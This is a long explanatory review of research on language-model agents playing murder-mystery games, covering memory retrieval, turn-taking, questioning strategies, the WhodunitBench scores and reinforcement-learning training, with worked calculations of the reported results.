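A longer conversation would give the agents time to move on from the lipstick, but wouldn't guarantee that they did. In the human games, every culprit player reported mostly or entirely achieving their goals, while 64% of the other players mostly or entirely failed to achieve theirs. Yamamoto and colleagues suggest that inexperienced players still did not have enough time to develop the discussion. In Murder Mystery Agents, long-term memory also works poorly in conversations of around 30 turns, and the agents begin to drift off topic. Li and colleagues, using hidden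 profiles, also found that longer discussion doesn't necessarily help.

The program's design suggests two further causes, though these are inferences that Nonomura and Mori did not test. The first is the program's memory, which fetches notes that resemble the last remark. A remark about the lipstick therefore tends to bring back notes about the lipstick, which encourage another remark about it. A prompt from one of the other conversations shows how narrow the selection can be. Kozue has just suggested that someone approached Erika after Takeshi left, and has asked Masato where he was. Of the five notes the program fetches for Masato, three are about Takeshi and Erika, and the other two only record that Kozue asked questions.

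Nonomura and Mori adapted their memory from *Generative Agents* (2023), in which Park and colleagues simulated the daily life of 25 characters. That system scores a memory on more than its similarity to the present situation:

score = α₁ · recency + α₂ · importance + α₃ · relevance

Here recency measures how recently the agent used the memory, and relevance is the cosine similarity. A model scores importance when it stores the memory, for example 2 for cleaning a room and 8 for asking someone out on a date. Murder Mystery Agents also has an importance score, but uses it to choose speakers, not notes.

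The difference could matter in the gardener case. Suppose the last remark is about boots. A note about the mud has a relevance of 0.8 and an importance of 0.3, while a note that the victim was alive at 21:40 has a relevance of 0.2 and an importance of 1. If the program ranks notes by relevance alone, it fetches the note about the mud. If it adds relevance and importance and ignores recency, it fetches the note about the victim, which scores 1.2 against 1.1. This works only if the model gives that note a high importance score when storing it, which it may not do before anyone has worked out the solution.

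Memory cannot be the whole explanation, however. By turn 10 of the lipstick conversation, all five turns in the shared transcript were about the lipstick, which must have made it hard to ignore. But in turn 9 Masato mentioned Erika's argument, although Kozue's remark about it had already dropped out of the transcript. He probably got this from a stored note or his own earlier thoughts. He had another topic available and used it to speculate about the lipstick. The players also had their private clues throughout, because each agent's character sheet stayed in its prompt.

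The second inferred cause is the duty to answer, though it explains little in this conversation. If someone asks Yukiko about the lipstick, the next turn must also be about the lipstick, even if Masato has something better to say. The duty forced Yukiko to reply in turn 6, and perhaps Takeshi in turn 7, since she had asked whether the lipstick was a prank. Nobody had singled out Kozue or Masato before the last three turns, so they could have raised any subject. In the random-order example, nobody had a duty to answer, yet the conversation also stays on one subject, Takeshi's movements, for all ten turns.

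Another possible explanation is that models tend to repeat themselves when they talk to each other, whatever the memory or speaking rule. *Convergence of Outputs When Two Large Language Models Interact* (2025) reports that many conversations between two models became repetitive after some steps, even without shared memory or system instructions. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) had pairs of models debate for 20 turns. When both sides were the same model, their replies settled into patterns typical of that model across 20 topics. GPT-4o wrote the remarks of all four players on Ghost Island, so the players may have shared such a tendency. However, the debates had fixed topics, so they are weak evidence of whether a group would move from one clue to another.

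Some separate evidence suggests that memory may help keep discussions stuck on one clue. *MemBubble* (2026) tested six models and five memory systems and found that responses became less varied with memory, but the task was to use people's preferences from past conversations, which is rather different from solving a crime. A more direct test would rerun the Ghost Island conversations with the same speaking rule and change only how the program fetches notes. If the agents still spent six turns on the lipstick after notes about other clues appeared in their prompts, retrieval would probably not be the cause.

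### Evasion that may be good play

Even when players were required to answer, GPT-4 found about 40 ignored questions in the 50 conversations that used this rule. In some cases the agent asked a new question instead of answering, but in others it may have been trying to protect a secret.

In one example, Kozue asks Takeshi whether he knows what Erika might have been hiding. Takeshi says he met Erika at the observation deck, but "she didn't seem to be carrying anything". In another, Takeshi suggests that something important may be hidden in Erika's lipstick. Yukiko replies, "Maybe so. But first, we need to think about this ring," and says that someone seems to have switched it.

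Yukiko's reply makes sense for a player who must keep the lipstick secret. Nonomura and Mori list it as a breakdown because she didn't respond as the conversation led the others to expect. But under the experts' guide, a conversation earns 3 points if a player notices that someone has switched the ring, so a remark listed as a breakdown can also earn points. The conversation would also have earned 3 points if Yukiko had told the truth about the lipstick, but she would have given up her secret.

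Human players may face a similar conflict. In the games that Yamamoto and colleagues recorded, players who did worse at their goals rated their own participation in the discussion about 4 points higher on a 100-point scale. The researchers suggest that active players give away more of their own secrets or make enemies by asking about other players' secrets. With only 16 participants, a difference this small could easily be due to chance.

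Researchers could check whether Yukiko's evasion was strategic by deleting her sheet's instruction to hide the lipstick and replaying the same question. If she still talked about the ring, confusion would be the more likely explanation. They could also read the plan she produced just before speaking, but this would be weaker evidence because GPT-3.5-turbo wrote the plans and GPT-4o, which wrote the remarks, may not have followed them.

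Sometimes an agent fails to answer just because it is slow. Tanaka, Uchiyama and colleagues (*Beyond What to Say*, 2026) built agents for Werewolf, a game in which villagers try to find and vote out a hidden werewolf. Silence can be useful, since a player who reveals too much may become the werewolf's next target, but it can also look suspicious. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Luna, a much newer model than the models used in the Ghost Island experiment.

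Their method also requires an agent to answer when someone addresses it. A model scores each of the agent's possible contributions from 1 to 5, based partly on how useful the information is and whether it might expose a secret. If the last remark addressed nobody in particular, the agent speaks when its best idea scores at least 4.0. If the last remark was a question to another player, the agent can break in when the score reaches 4.3. A player with an important clue could use this to get a group off the subject of lipstick, although abrupt changes of topic lower the score.

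Tanaka and colleagues compared this with a simpler version that ignored the value of an idea and spoke 30% of the time when the floor was open. Ten people watched a total of 60 games. Their ratings of the two versions did not differ significantly on any of six questions. When asked which version seemed more natural, four preferred the simpler one, three preferred the fuller one and three had no preference.

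The most common complaint about the fuller version was that players did not respond to direct questions. Tanaka and colleagues attribute this to delay, because each response took five model calls instead of two and the conversation could move on before a player answered. Viewers saw only the silence, so they could have mistaken a slow response for a werewolf avoiding the question.

### A discussion without a vote

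Nonomura and Mori designed their points system on the hypothesis that smooth conversation helps players reason logically and so solve the case. Better turn-taking made the conversations smoother and more highly rated, but the agents never named a suspect, so the study could not measure whether it also helped them identify the culprit. Nonomura and Mori acknowledge this limitation.

The experts' points give only a rough idea of how close the groups came to solving the murder. Any conversation that revealed a killer should have scored at least 10 points. The average under the best speaking rule was 7.45, so at least a quarter of the conversations must have scored less than 10 and revealed neither killer. The true proportion is probably higher, because conversations also earned points for ordinary facts. But players might still have voted for Kozue after a discussion in which nobody openly accused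 her.

The Ghost Island experiment could easily have included a vote. After turn 10, the program could have asked Masato, Yukiko and Takeshi to name Erika's killer. Each knows that they didn't kill her, so each would have three suspects. Asking all three players in each of the 150 conversations would have taken 450 more model calls. For a full-information condition, one agent could have read all three of their character sheets, but not Kozue's, which would give away the answer. WhodunitBench, a separate benchmark, does score both role-playing and naming the murderer.

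## Jubensha agents and PLAYER*: players that question one another

The agents that Wu and colleagues built for jubensha in 2023 voted at the end of each game. They also answered two sets of questions about the case. The first tested whether an agent had learned the other players' facts, and the second tested whether it could combine them. Most of the design focused on the answers that agents gave each other, while PLAYER*, a system from 2024, focuses on the questions. PLAYER* also drops players who look innocent from consideration, which saves money but could make it overlook the murderer.

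### Giving fuller answers

Wu and colleagues, whose paper appeared in conference proceedings in August 2024, collected 1,115 jubensha scripts in Chinese. The scripts average 129,000 tokens, the word fragments that a model reads. The experiments used four text-only games for four or five players. GPT-3.5 played every role because it was cheaper than GPT-4 and at the time could read longer prompts, up to about 16,000 tokens.

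Three modules help an agent answer a question. The first, a memory like the one on Ghost Island, fetches the five stored records most similar to the current event.

The second module, self-refinement, helps the agent add details it left out of its answer. The agent drafts an answer, splits the question into smaller ones, and uses those to find relevant facts in its own script. It then adds any that are missing from the draft. For example, a player asked about her evening might first mention only dinner, and then add whom she met on the way there and when.

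The third module, self-verification, looks for things the agent made up. It splits the answer into separate facts and compares each with the script. An answer to the host passes if at least 70% of its facts are accurate, at least four are correct and it runs to 350 words. For another player's question, the thresholds are 60%, one correct fact and 30 words. If an answer fails, the agent tries again, up to a set limit. If every attempt fails, the program uses the one with the highest score:

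score = accuracy + correct facts + correct facts that include a time + words / 200

This formula rewards quantity much more than accuracy, which can add at most 1 point. Suppose the host asks for a player's movements and the agent makes two attempts. The first has 200 words and four facts, all correct, two of them with times. It is too short to pass and scores 1 + 4 + 2 + 1 = 8. The second has 400 words, six correct facts (three with times) and four false ones. It fails on accuracy but scores 0.6 + 6 + 3 + 2 = 11.6, so the program would send the second answer.

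### What the agents learned about each other

Wu and colleagues measured how much information had spread by testing the agents on 720 factual questions, which GPT models wrote from the scripts. One example is when Dr Ling met Mate Zhang (at 18:20). Each agent answered questions about its own script and about scripts it had never seen.

| Modules | Own script | Other civilians' scripts | Murderer's script |
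|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.0% | 30.0% | 32.1% |
| Memory | 75.9% | 40.9% | 38.0% |
| Memory and self-refinement | 75.7% | 46.7% | 48.7% |
| All three, up to three attempts | 77.2% | 49.5% | 51.4% |

Agents with no memory of the game still answered about 30% of the questions about other players correctly, probably because the scripts overlap. Dr Ling's script, for instance, describes her meeting with Mate Zhang. An agent that could consult its script while answering scored only 77%, so that is a more realistic ceiling than 100%. The three modules closed about two-fifths of the gap between these two scores.

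Memory and self-refinement account for most of the improvement; self-verification added less than three percentage points. The agents also put more of their scripts into the conversation, as they must to disclose what they know. Of all the three-word sequences found in either the scripts or the discussions, 2.7% occurred in both when agents had only memory, and 7.7% when they had all three modules.

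The results for the murderer's script are odd, though. A murderer may lie, so the other players should find it harder to learn what is in that script. They did when the agents had only memory, but with all three modules they knew the murderer's script slightly better than they knew one another's. The description of the modules makes no exception for the murderer. If the murderer's agent also had to add missing facts and check its answers against its script, the modules made it more honest than the rules require, and a civilian victory would be partly due to the murderer's poor play.

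### The noise in the ventilation duct

An agent gains little from learning another player's facts if it can't connect them, so Wu and colleagues wrote 56 inferential questions by hand. Answering them requires facts from different characters.

One example comes from a case aboard a cruise ship. Dr Ling intends to kill a passenger called Boss Yang and prepares to reach his cabin through the ventilation duct at 23:00. She hears thumping in the duct, and when she arrives at 23:20, he is already dead. Secretary Wen's script explains the noise, because Wen left Boss Yang's room through the same duct at 23:00. Dr Ling doesn't know who was in the duct, and Wen doesn't know that anybody heard her. The matching time and place connect their accounts.

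Wu and colleagues gave agents the answer "Secretary Wen", without telling them it was correct, and asked them to justify it. An agent without memory cited a missing key to a medical cabinet and Wen's job with Boss Yang. With memory, the agent placed a noise at 23:00, but relied on a possible motive to connect it with Wen. With all three modules, the agent's answer included Wen's wait in a duct, but not when it happened. Only an agent that could consult every script matched the time of the wait with the time of the noise.

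GPT-4 graded the four explanations 3, 4, 5 and 5 out of 5. The third explanation's 5 is too generous, because nothing in it shows that Wen was in the duct at the right time. Wu and colleagues themselves call its conclusion merely plausible. Readers also can't tell from the explanation whether Wen never mentioned the time or the agent failed to retrieve it from memory.

Across all the inferential questions, players with all three modules did better than players with fewer, and agents with access to every script did better still when GPT-4 answered. Given the same information from the same games, GPT-4 got two to nearly three times as many questions right as GPT-3.5. The discussions were already over, so this difference comes entirely from how the models used what the players had said.

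Agents with all three modules also had the highest culprit accuracy and won the most games for the civilians. To reduce the effect of chance, Wu and colleagues ran each game three times with each set of modules and had agents vote ten times without remembering their earlier votes. They think these agents did better because they had enough information to reconstruct the crime. This explanation fits the results on the factual questions, although an unusually candid murderer would have produced the same pattern.

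### How PLAYER* chooses a question

In ThinkThrice, the system that Wu and colleagues built, an agent writes each question from its script and the conversation so far. Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2024) gave agents a more deliberate way to ask questions in PLAYER\*. The idea comes from algorithms such as BIT\*, which find a route for a robot by sampling possible positions instead of mapping all of them. *Questioning the Unknown*, a revised version of the paper, calls the same system Questum.

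Before an agent questions someone, the program asks the agent's own language model multiple-choice questions, which Zhu and colleagues call sensors. It also gives the model relevant passages from the agent's script and the dialogue.

| Sensor | What the model judges | Possible readings |
|---|---|---|
| Emotion | How the agent feels about the other character | Positive, neutral, negative |
| Motivation | Whether that character had a motive | Yes, no |
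| Suspicion | Whether that character had the opportunity | Yes, no |
| Information value | Whether more questions to that character are likely to help | High, medium, low |

The first three help the agent write a question, and all four help it decide whom to keep questioning. Zhu and colleagues also tried sensors for physical evidence and past conflicts. Extra sensors made the prompts longer and more expensive but added less and less information, so they settled on emotion, motive and opportunity.

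They describe a round of play with three functions:

*S* = *f*_sensor(*C*′, *D*)

*q* = *f*_question(*C*′, *D*, *S*)

*s* = *f*_prune(*A*, *S*, *P*)

*C*′ is the relevant part of the agent's script, *D* is the dialogue about the character in question, and *S* is the set of sensor readings. The agent uses these to form a question *q*. After hearing the answers, it updates its readings and reduces the set of players *A* to a list of suspects *s*. *P* is the estimated chance that another question to the same person will reveal something useful. It depends on the dialogue and on how many questions that person has already been asked, on the assumption that each new question tends to reveal less than the last. This gives the agent a reason to question someone else, which could limit topic fixation when the topic is one person.

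Each agent keeps a separate list of suspects for every victim. In *Solitary Boat Firefly*, which has six players and four victims, Tian Chou's lists form a table with four rows, one for each victim, and five columns, one for each other player. The row for the victim Cui Shouheng might be [1, 0, 0, 1, 0], meaning that she suspects the first and fourth of the other players, Zhou Lianyi and Yannan. In the next round she questions only those two about Cui's death. The standard game has three rounds, with one question to each suspect per round. Scores peaked at about three rounds and then levelled off or fell slightly.

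### Scores on twelve games

Zhu and colleagues tested the system on 12 games with 1,482 multiple-choice questions, which four human annotators wrote after reading the scripts and playing some games. The set, called WellPlay, has three kinds of question:

- 117 objective questions, worth 10 points each, ask about a character's goals, such as naming the killer or finding out who stole a wallet.
- 800 reasoning questions, worth 5 points each, ask how, why, where and when the crime happened, how the murderer knew the victim, and which two people look most suspicious.
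- 565 relations questions, worth 2 points each, ask how characters are connected. One character may be another's colleague and mentor and also envy him.

They compared PLAYER* with three other methods. In a method adapted from earlier agents for the game Werewolf, the agent picks from ten prepared questions, such as when someone last saw the victim, and fits its choice to the case. In the objective-guided method, the agent first considers which of its goals it has yet to achieve. ThinkThrice is the third. Two further runs had no conversation at all. In one the agents had only their own scripts, and in the other they could consult everybody's. GPT-3.5 ran all of them, in early 2024. These are the revised results:

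| Method | Votes won by civilians | Objective | Reasoning | Relations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own script, no conversation | 1.6% | 12.0% | 33.6% | 36.0% |
| Prepared questions | 12.7% | 16.0% | 34.3% | 42.5% |
| Objective-guided | 6.3% | 12.3% | 34.9% | 47.3% |
| ThinkThrice | 11.1% | 16.2% | 38.4% | 40.5% |
| PLAYER* | 22.2% | 28.8% | 42.3% | 47.1% |
| All scripts, no conversation | 30.0% | 37.0% | 50.8% | 51.3% |

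PLAYER* won twice as many votes as ThinkThrice and earned about 41% of the available points, compared with about 35% for ThinkThrice. The civilians still lost more than three-quarters of the votes.

Objective-guided agents matched PLAYER* on relations questions but won only 6.3% of votes, so knowing who was connected to whom hardly helped them catch a murderer. ThinkThrice worked to produce fuller answers but won no more votes than agents that asked the ten prepared questions.

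In the first version of the paper, PLAYER* answered 40.7% of objective questions correctly, compared with 37.0% for agents that could consult every script. In the revised version, PLAYER* fell to 28.8%, while the score for agents with all the scripts stayed the same.

Thirty per cent of votes is a poor result for agents with access to every script, but bad deduction may not fully explain it. For each question, the program gives the agents only passages that seem relevant, and Zhu and colleagues limited script text to 5,000 tokens. A single character's script in *Solitary Boat Firefly* averages nearly 8,900. Some of the decisive facts may never have reached the prompt, so this is a weaker test of deduction than one in which the agents see the full scripts.

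The models in both studies are years out of date, so the comparisons between methods are more useful than the percentages. Later work has also tried changing the model instead of the procedure around it. *Collaborative Multi-Agent Scripts Generation for Enhancing Imperfect-Information Reasoning in Murder Mystery Games* uses reinforcement learning to reward reasoning that suits the character, and reports better extraction of hidden facts.

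### Does pruning lose the murderer?

Playing all 12 games once with PLAYER* cost $17.86, compared with $38.33 for the prepared questions, $40.46 for ThinkThrice and $46.16 for the objective-guided method. To see where the savings came from, Zhu and colleagues removed the sensors and the pruner, the step that shortens the list of suspects.

| Version | Share of points | Cost of 12 games | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
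| Complete | 40.7% | $17.86 | 5.7 hours |
| No pruner | 39.6% | $28.73 | 9.9 hours |
| No sensors | 37.9% | $15.06 | 4.5 hours |
| Neither | 35.7% | $19.14 | 6.6 hours |

Sensors add $9.59 to the cost when agents keep questioning everyone, but only $2.80 when agents prune their list of suspects. Much of the saving from pruning therefore comes from not taking sensor readings on people the agent no longer suspects.

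The agent may stop questioning the murderer. Suppose the nephew in the gardener case is himself a player, and Ines is a PLAYER* agent. After the introductions, her sensors would probably show motive and opportunity for the gardener and neither for the nephew, who supposedly left for his train. In the pruning prompt, Zhu and colleagues ask the model to select the most suspicious people and try to reduce their number. The nephew would then drop off the list, and Ines would never ask him how he got to the city.

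Early pruning is most likely to go wrong in a hidden profile, where the group needs to ask more questions. It can also cut off a useful witness. Maud knows that the railway cancelled the train, but she has no motive and nobody places her near the study, so an agent that questions only suspects has no reason to speak to her again. The information-value sensor could flag her, but the pruning prompt tells the agent to pick suspicious people, which excludes her.

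Several features of the design reduce the risk. Zhu and colleagues let an agent add suspects or return to someone it had overlooked, but the prompt they print has the model choose from its current suspects, and it isn't obvious how a dropped player gets back on the list. Agents also hear each other's exchanges, so the nephew escapes questioning only if every civilian drops him. This helps less when the same model plays all the civilians and they have heard the same introductions. The prompt for the closing questions also leaves out the suspect list, so an agent can still vote for someone it stopped questioning.

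Zhu and colleagues do not report how often civilians dropped the real murderer. Their closest evidence is that the overall score was slightly higher with the pruner than without it. But objective questions, which include naming the killer, account for only 1,170 of the 6,300 available points. If pruning cut accuracy on those questions by five percentage points, the overall score would fall by less than one percentage point, and a small improvement on the reasoning questions could offset that loss.

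Measuring the risk would take little extra work, since the program already produces a suspect list for every agent, victim and round. Researchers could count how often the murderer is missing from these lists, and check whether agents that dropped the murderer early later voted for someone else.

### Against human murderers

Zhu and colleagues also had four people play against the agents. Anyone who repeats a game already knows who did it, so the participants always played the murderer, and agents played everyone else. The participants played *Sin*, *Deadly Fountain* and *Riverside Inn*, each with four roles, against all four methods, for a total of 49 hours, and rated the agents from 1 to 5.

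| | Prepared questions | Objective-guided | ThinkThrice | PLAYER* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Votes won by the agents | 11% | 33% | 33% | 67% |
| Advancing the story | 1.50 | 2.08 | 2.67 | 3.50 |
| Quality of questions | 1.67 | 1.58 | 2.08 | 3.25 |
| Quality of answers | 2.83 | 2.92 | 3.00 | 3.50 |
| Playing the role | 2.25 | 2.17 | 2.33 | 2.83 |
| Speed | 1.17 | 1.33 | 1.17 | 2.50 |

The older agents were tedious to play with. Two of the three scored below 2 for questions. In the rating guide, a 2 for questions means that most had little relevance and the agent often repeated itself, and a 1 for speed means extremely slow replies or long silences. PLAYER* improved most on moving the story forward and asking good questions, and least on playing a character and giving good answers.

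Zhu and colleagues illustrate the difference with an inspector who questions Farmer Jack about the murder of Merchant Green. With a prepared question, the inspector asks whether Jack noticed anything unusual between Green and the other villagers, and Jack says no. With PLAYER*, the inspector asks what the person Jack saw leaving Green's house was wearing and which way they went, and Jack describes dark clothes and a hurried walk towards a mountain path. The second question is better, but part of its advantage comes from already knowing about the sighting, which the prepared question doesn't mention.

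The agents' 67% is also much higher than their 22% against murderers played by a model. But these were three of the smaller games, and with four players a civilian has only three people to suspect. Four participants are also too few to show that people are easier opponents than models.

In this trial, the methods that people rated higher overall generally caught more murderers, and PLAYER* came first on both measures. But the raters were the people playing the murderers, and a player who has just been caught has good reason to think that the agents asked the right questions.

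## WhodunitBench: role-playing scores and naming the murderer

Only four people rated the agents in the PLAYER* trial. WhodunitBench allows a broader comparison because it scores both how well a model plays its character and how often it finds the murderer. Across eleven models, the worst role-players also did poorly at finding the murderer, but among the rest, models with better role-playing scores did not vote correctly more often.

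### Fifty scripts and several scores

For *WhodunitBench*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2024) collected 50 real game scripts with the help of five experienced players. They left out stories with time travel or body-swapping so that players could solve every case with ordinary logic. Some clues are pictures, such as maps and floor plans, so the players are models that can process images as well as text. Players introduce themselves, discuss the case, explain who they think did it and why, and then vote.

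In what Xie and colleagues call the arena, one model plays all the innocent characters and another plays the murderer. The innocent side wins by identifying the murderer, and its win rate leaves out tied votes and games that ended in a technical error. Other scores cover separate skills:

| Score | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Role-playing | How natural the agent's dialogue is, with GPT-4 giving a mark out of 10 |
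| Key clues stated | The share of the clues needed for the solution that the agent brings up |
| Key characters questioned | The share of characters with critical clues in their scripts whom the agent questions |
| Multi-step reasoning | The share of 1,308 multiple-choice questions that the agent answers correctly |
| Case explanation | How well the agent's account of the method and motive matches the real solution, as marked by GPT-4 |

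In one reasoning question, a text clue describes a knife wound on the left side of the victim's chest, and a picture shows that the victim's organs were the mirror image of a normal person's. A player can infer that the heart was on the right, so the knife wound was not the fatal one. This takes two steps, while 59% of the questions need only one and 3% need five or more.

### Good role-playing with hardly any clues

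Xie and colleagues tested each model with ordinary prompts and with chain-of-thought prompts, which tell a model to reason step by step before answering. The role-playing and clue scores in the table come from games against a very simple murderer, and the win rates are averages over all opponents in the arena.

| Model | Role-playing, ordinary prompt | Key clues stated | Role-playing, chain of thought | Key clues stated | Win rate |
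|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yi-Vision | 7.16 | 2.4% | 7.20 | 2.8% | 11.1% |
| Qwen-VL-Plus | 7.15 | 0.7% | 7.09 | 0.8% | 10.6% |
| Gemini | 7.45 | 10.7% | 7.22 | 10.8% | 16.9% |
| Claude | 8.00 | 9.5% | 7.89 | 12.1% | 19.2% |
| GPT-4V | 7.98 | 9.5% | 6.43 | 19.6% | 24.2% |

Qwen-VL-Plus scored more than 7 out of 10 for role-playing but stated less than 1% of the key clues. When it was supposed to be reasoning about the murder, it asked, "Which song do you like the most?" With chain-of-thought prompts, GPT-4V's role-playing score fell by about 1.5 points, but it stated twice as many key clues.

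A correlation coefficient, *r*, measures how closely two sets of numbers rise and fall together, from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no linear relationship. Between role-playing scores and win rates, *r* is 0.93 with ordinary prompts and −0.29 with chain of thought. Between key clues stated and win rates, it is 0.84 with ordinary prompts and 0.99 with chain of thought. The clue score looks like the more dependable guide to win rates, but with only five models, a single one can reverse the result, as GPT-4V did here.

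The simple murderer looks up each question in its own script and replies "I don't know" if it finds nothing. If someone accuses it and the script confirms its guilt, it confesses. GPT-4V still beat it in only 25% of games, and the five models averaged 17.7%, the same as the average against Claude. Most of the detectives' failures can therefore be explained without skilful lying by the murderer.

Opponents caught Gemini most often when it played the murderer, in 21.4% of games. They caught GPT-4V, the best detective of the five models, in only 12.7%, less often than they caught Qwen-VL-Plus (16.3%). These rates only partly fit Xie and colleagues' suggestion that stronger models talk too much as the murderer and give themselves away.

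### What a guess would score

A win rate of 24% could be poor or quite good, depending on the number of suspects. In a game with *n* players and one murderer, an innocent player who guesses at random among the others is right with probability 1/(*n* − 1). If everyone, including the murderer, votes at random for somebody else, each player is equally likely to get the most votes, so a vote that doesn't end in a tie picks the murderer with probability 1/*n*.

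Zhu and colleagues put the usual size of a murder mystery at 4 to 12 players, which gives this range:

| Players | One innocent player guessing | Whole group voting at random |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 33% | 25% |
| 5 | 25% | 20% |
| 6 | 20% | 17% |
| 8 | 14% | 13% |
| 12 | 9% | 8% |

The 50 scripts have different numbers of characters, so the win rate expected from chance varies too. GPT-4V's win rate would be no better than chance in games with four characters, but about three times chance in games with twelve. Xie and colleagues give a guessing score of 25% for the multiple-choice questions but none for the vote, so it is hard to say whether the weaker models were doing more than guessing when they voted.

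### Eleven models compared

Junlin Xie, who led WhodunitBench, later worked with Keyang Zhong and others to train models to play these games. Their paper, *Collaborative Multi-Agent Scripts Generation for Enhancing Imperfect-Information Reasoning in Murder Mystery Games*, lists scores for eleven models without that training.

| Model | Role-playing (out of 10) | Culprit accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | 7.89 | 19.2% |
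| Gemma 3 27B | 7.61 | 15.8% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 24B | 7.53 | 33.1% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 7.34 | 19.5% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 7.22 | 16.9% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 7.16 | 17.1% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 7.11 | 25.6% |
| GPT-4V | 6.43 | 24.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 3B | 4.69 | 20.1% |
| Llama 3.2 Vision 11B | 3.95 | 11.7% |
| LLaVA 13B | 2.17 | 15.8% |

If *x* is a model's role-playing score, *y* its culprit accuracy, and *x̄* and *ȳ* the averages, then

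*r* = Σ(*x* − *x̄*)(*y* − *ȳ*) / √[Σ(*x* − *x̄*)² · Σ(*y* − *ȳ*)²]

The correlation between role-playing scores and success in naming the murderer is 0.42 across all eleven models (45.1 / √(34.3 × 343.2)). It falls to 0.01 (0.29 / √(7.31 × 242.0)) without LLaVA and Llama, the two weakest role-players.

Perhaps a model needs some minimum ability to hold a conversation and stay in character, and beyond this point better role-playing doesn't help it find the murderer. Gemma 3 27B and Mistral Small scored within a tenth of a point of each other in role-playing, but Mistral named the murderer twice as often.

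Eleven models are too few to establish this. The 95% confidence interval for the correlation of 0.42 runs from about −0.25 to 0.81. Leaving out the two weakest models also tends to shrink a correlation, because the remaining scores are closer together, with eight of the nine between 6.4 and 7.9.

The table also mixes two kinds of test. The accuracy figures for GPT-4V, Gemini and Claude are identical to their 2024 win rates in the arena, and their role-playing scores come from chain-of-thought prompts. Among the other eight models, the correlation is 0.50, and it falls to 0.14 without LLaVA and Llama. The pattern is similar, but the evidence is even weaker because only six models remain instead of nine.

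The other scores don't predict accuracy reliably either. Xie and colleagues found that reasoning scores had the strongest relationship with win rates in their five models, but across these eleven models, multi-step reasoning has a correlation of only 0.22 with accuracy. Case explanation correlates more strongly, at 0.71, but much of that correlation comes from Mistral, which leads on both measures. Without Mistral, case explanation and role-playing each have a correlation of 0.38 with accuracy.

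All eleven models date from early 2025 or earlier. Current models are far more capable, and if they all role-play well, their role-playing scores may differ even less.

### Rewarding questions to the murderer

Zhong and colleagues trained two versions of Qwen2.5-VL, with about 3 billion and 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), then measured their role-playing and accuracy. Training the same model can show what happens when it gets better at the game, which comparing different models can't.

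They first had a stronger model, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro, write 34 new murder mysteries, using separate prompts for the outline, the characters' scripts, the clues and a critique of the plot. The model then wrote sample dialogues, and questions about the cases with worked answers. The training data combined these with human-annotated material.

Training had two stages. In supervised fine-tuning, the small model learned to reproduce the sample dialogues and answers. In reinforcement learning, it produced several responses to the same prompt, a program gave each a reward, and training made the better ones more likely. The method, GRPO, compares each reward *rᵢ* with the mean *μ* and standard deviation *σ* of its group:

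*aᵢ* = (*rᵢ* − *μ*) / *σ*

A positive *aᵢ* makes a response more likely in future, and a negative one makes it less likely.

For tasks with a correct answer, such as a question about a script, the reward depends mostly on being right, with a little extra for using the required format. A wrong answer earns nothing, because otherwise the model could collect points just for formatting. For questions about pictures, the model also gets credit for citing the right pictures.

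A self-introduction has no single correct answer, so its reward is an LLM judge's score, *M*. When the model asks another player a question, the reward also depends on whom it asks:

reward = *γM* + (1 − *γ*)*C*

*C* is 1 if the model questions the murderer (called the "murder suspect" in WhodunitBench), 0.5 if it questions another player and 0 if it questions itself. The weight *γ* sets how much the judge's opinion counts.

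Suppose *γ* is 0.5, the judge's scores run from 0 to 1, and the model plays Ines in a version of the gardener case where the suspects are players. The judge gives the model's polished question for the gardener 0.8 and its clumsier question for the nephew 0.6. The first earns 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.65, and the second earns 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.8. With only these two in the group, *aᵢ* is −1 for the polished question and +1 for the clumsier one, so training pushes the model towards questioning the nephew.

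During training the program has the murderer's name, but in a new game the model has to identify the murderer by itself. The bonus can help it do so only if the model has learned to recognise signs of guilt. The bonus also undervalues witnesses such as Maud, who would count half as much as the nephew. The judge could offset this, since its instructions favour questions that expose a contradiction or a weak alibi.

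| Training | 3B role-playing | 3B accuracy | 7B role-playing | 7B accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.69 | 20.14% | 7.11 | 25.61% |
| Fine-tuning only | 4.76 | 24.62% | 5.12 | 26.13% |
| Reinforcement learning only | 5.32 | 34.32% | 5.68 | 35.48% |
| Both | 6.35 | 35.00% | 6.82 | 36.87% |

With both training stages, the 7B model's accuracy rose by more than 11 percentage points, while its role-playing score fell slightly. The 3B model improved on both measures. Most of the gain in accuracy came from reinforcement learning, which on its own made the 7B model much more accurate but noticeably worse at role-playing.

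The two models ended up with similar scores, so training may have taught them a similar style of play. That style would have been an improvement for the 3B model, which started at 4.69, but not for the 7B model, which started at 7.11. The 7B model's final drop of 0.29 points is small, however, and could be partly noise in the judging.

Zhong and colleagues also removed the reward for citing the right pictures, and each model's accuracy fell by about four percentage points. They did not do the same with the bonus for questioning the murderer, so its share of the improvement is unknown. Even after training, the better model named the wrong person, or nobody, in 63% of cases.

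### Does the judge agree with people?

A role-playing score might not predict a correct vote because the judge rates conversations poorly, or because a good conversation, even when rated correctly, has little to do with solving the case. These two explanations need separate tests.

Zhong and colleagues tested the judges. They took 100 samples of role-playing and 100 case explanations, and had DeepSeek-R1, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro score them. Agreement between the three, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.47 for role-playing and 0.58 for explanations. Kappa allows for agreement by luck:

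*κ* = (*pₒ* − *pₑ*) / (1 − *pₑ*)

Here *pₒ* is how often the judges agree and *pₑ* is how often they would agree by chance. If chance produced 40% agreement, a kappa of 0.47 would mean the judges agreed about 68% of the time.

Zhong and colleagues then compared the average of the three judges' scores with human scores. The rank correlation, which measures how similarly two sets of scores order the samples, was 0.62 for role-playing and 0.71 for explanations. If the scores roughly follow a bell curve, 0.62 means the judges and people would agree on which of two dialogues was better about 72% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

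The paper calls this a strong correlation. It is enough to tell a terrible performance from a good one, but small differences in score are less reliable. In 14% of the role-playing samples, the judges' average differed from the human score by at least three points on a ten-point scale. The explanations may have been easier to mark because the judge could compare them with the real solution.

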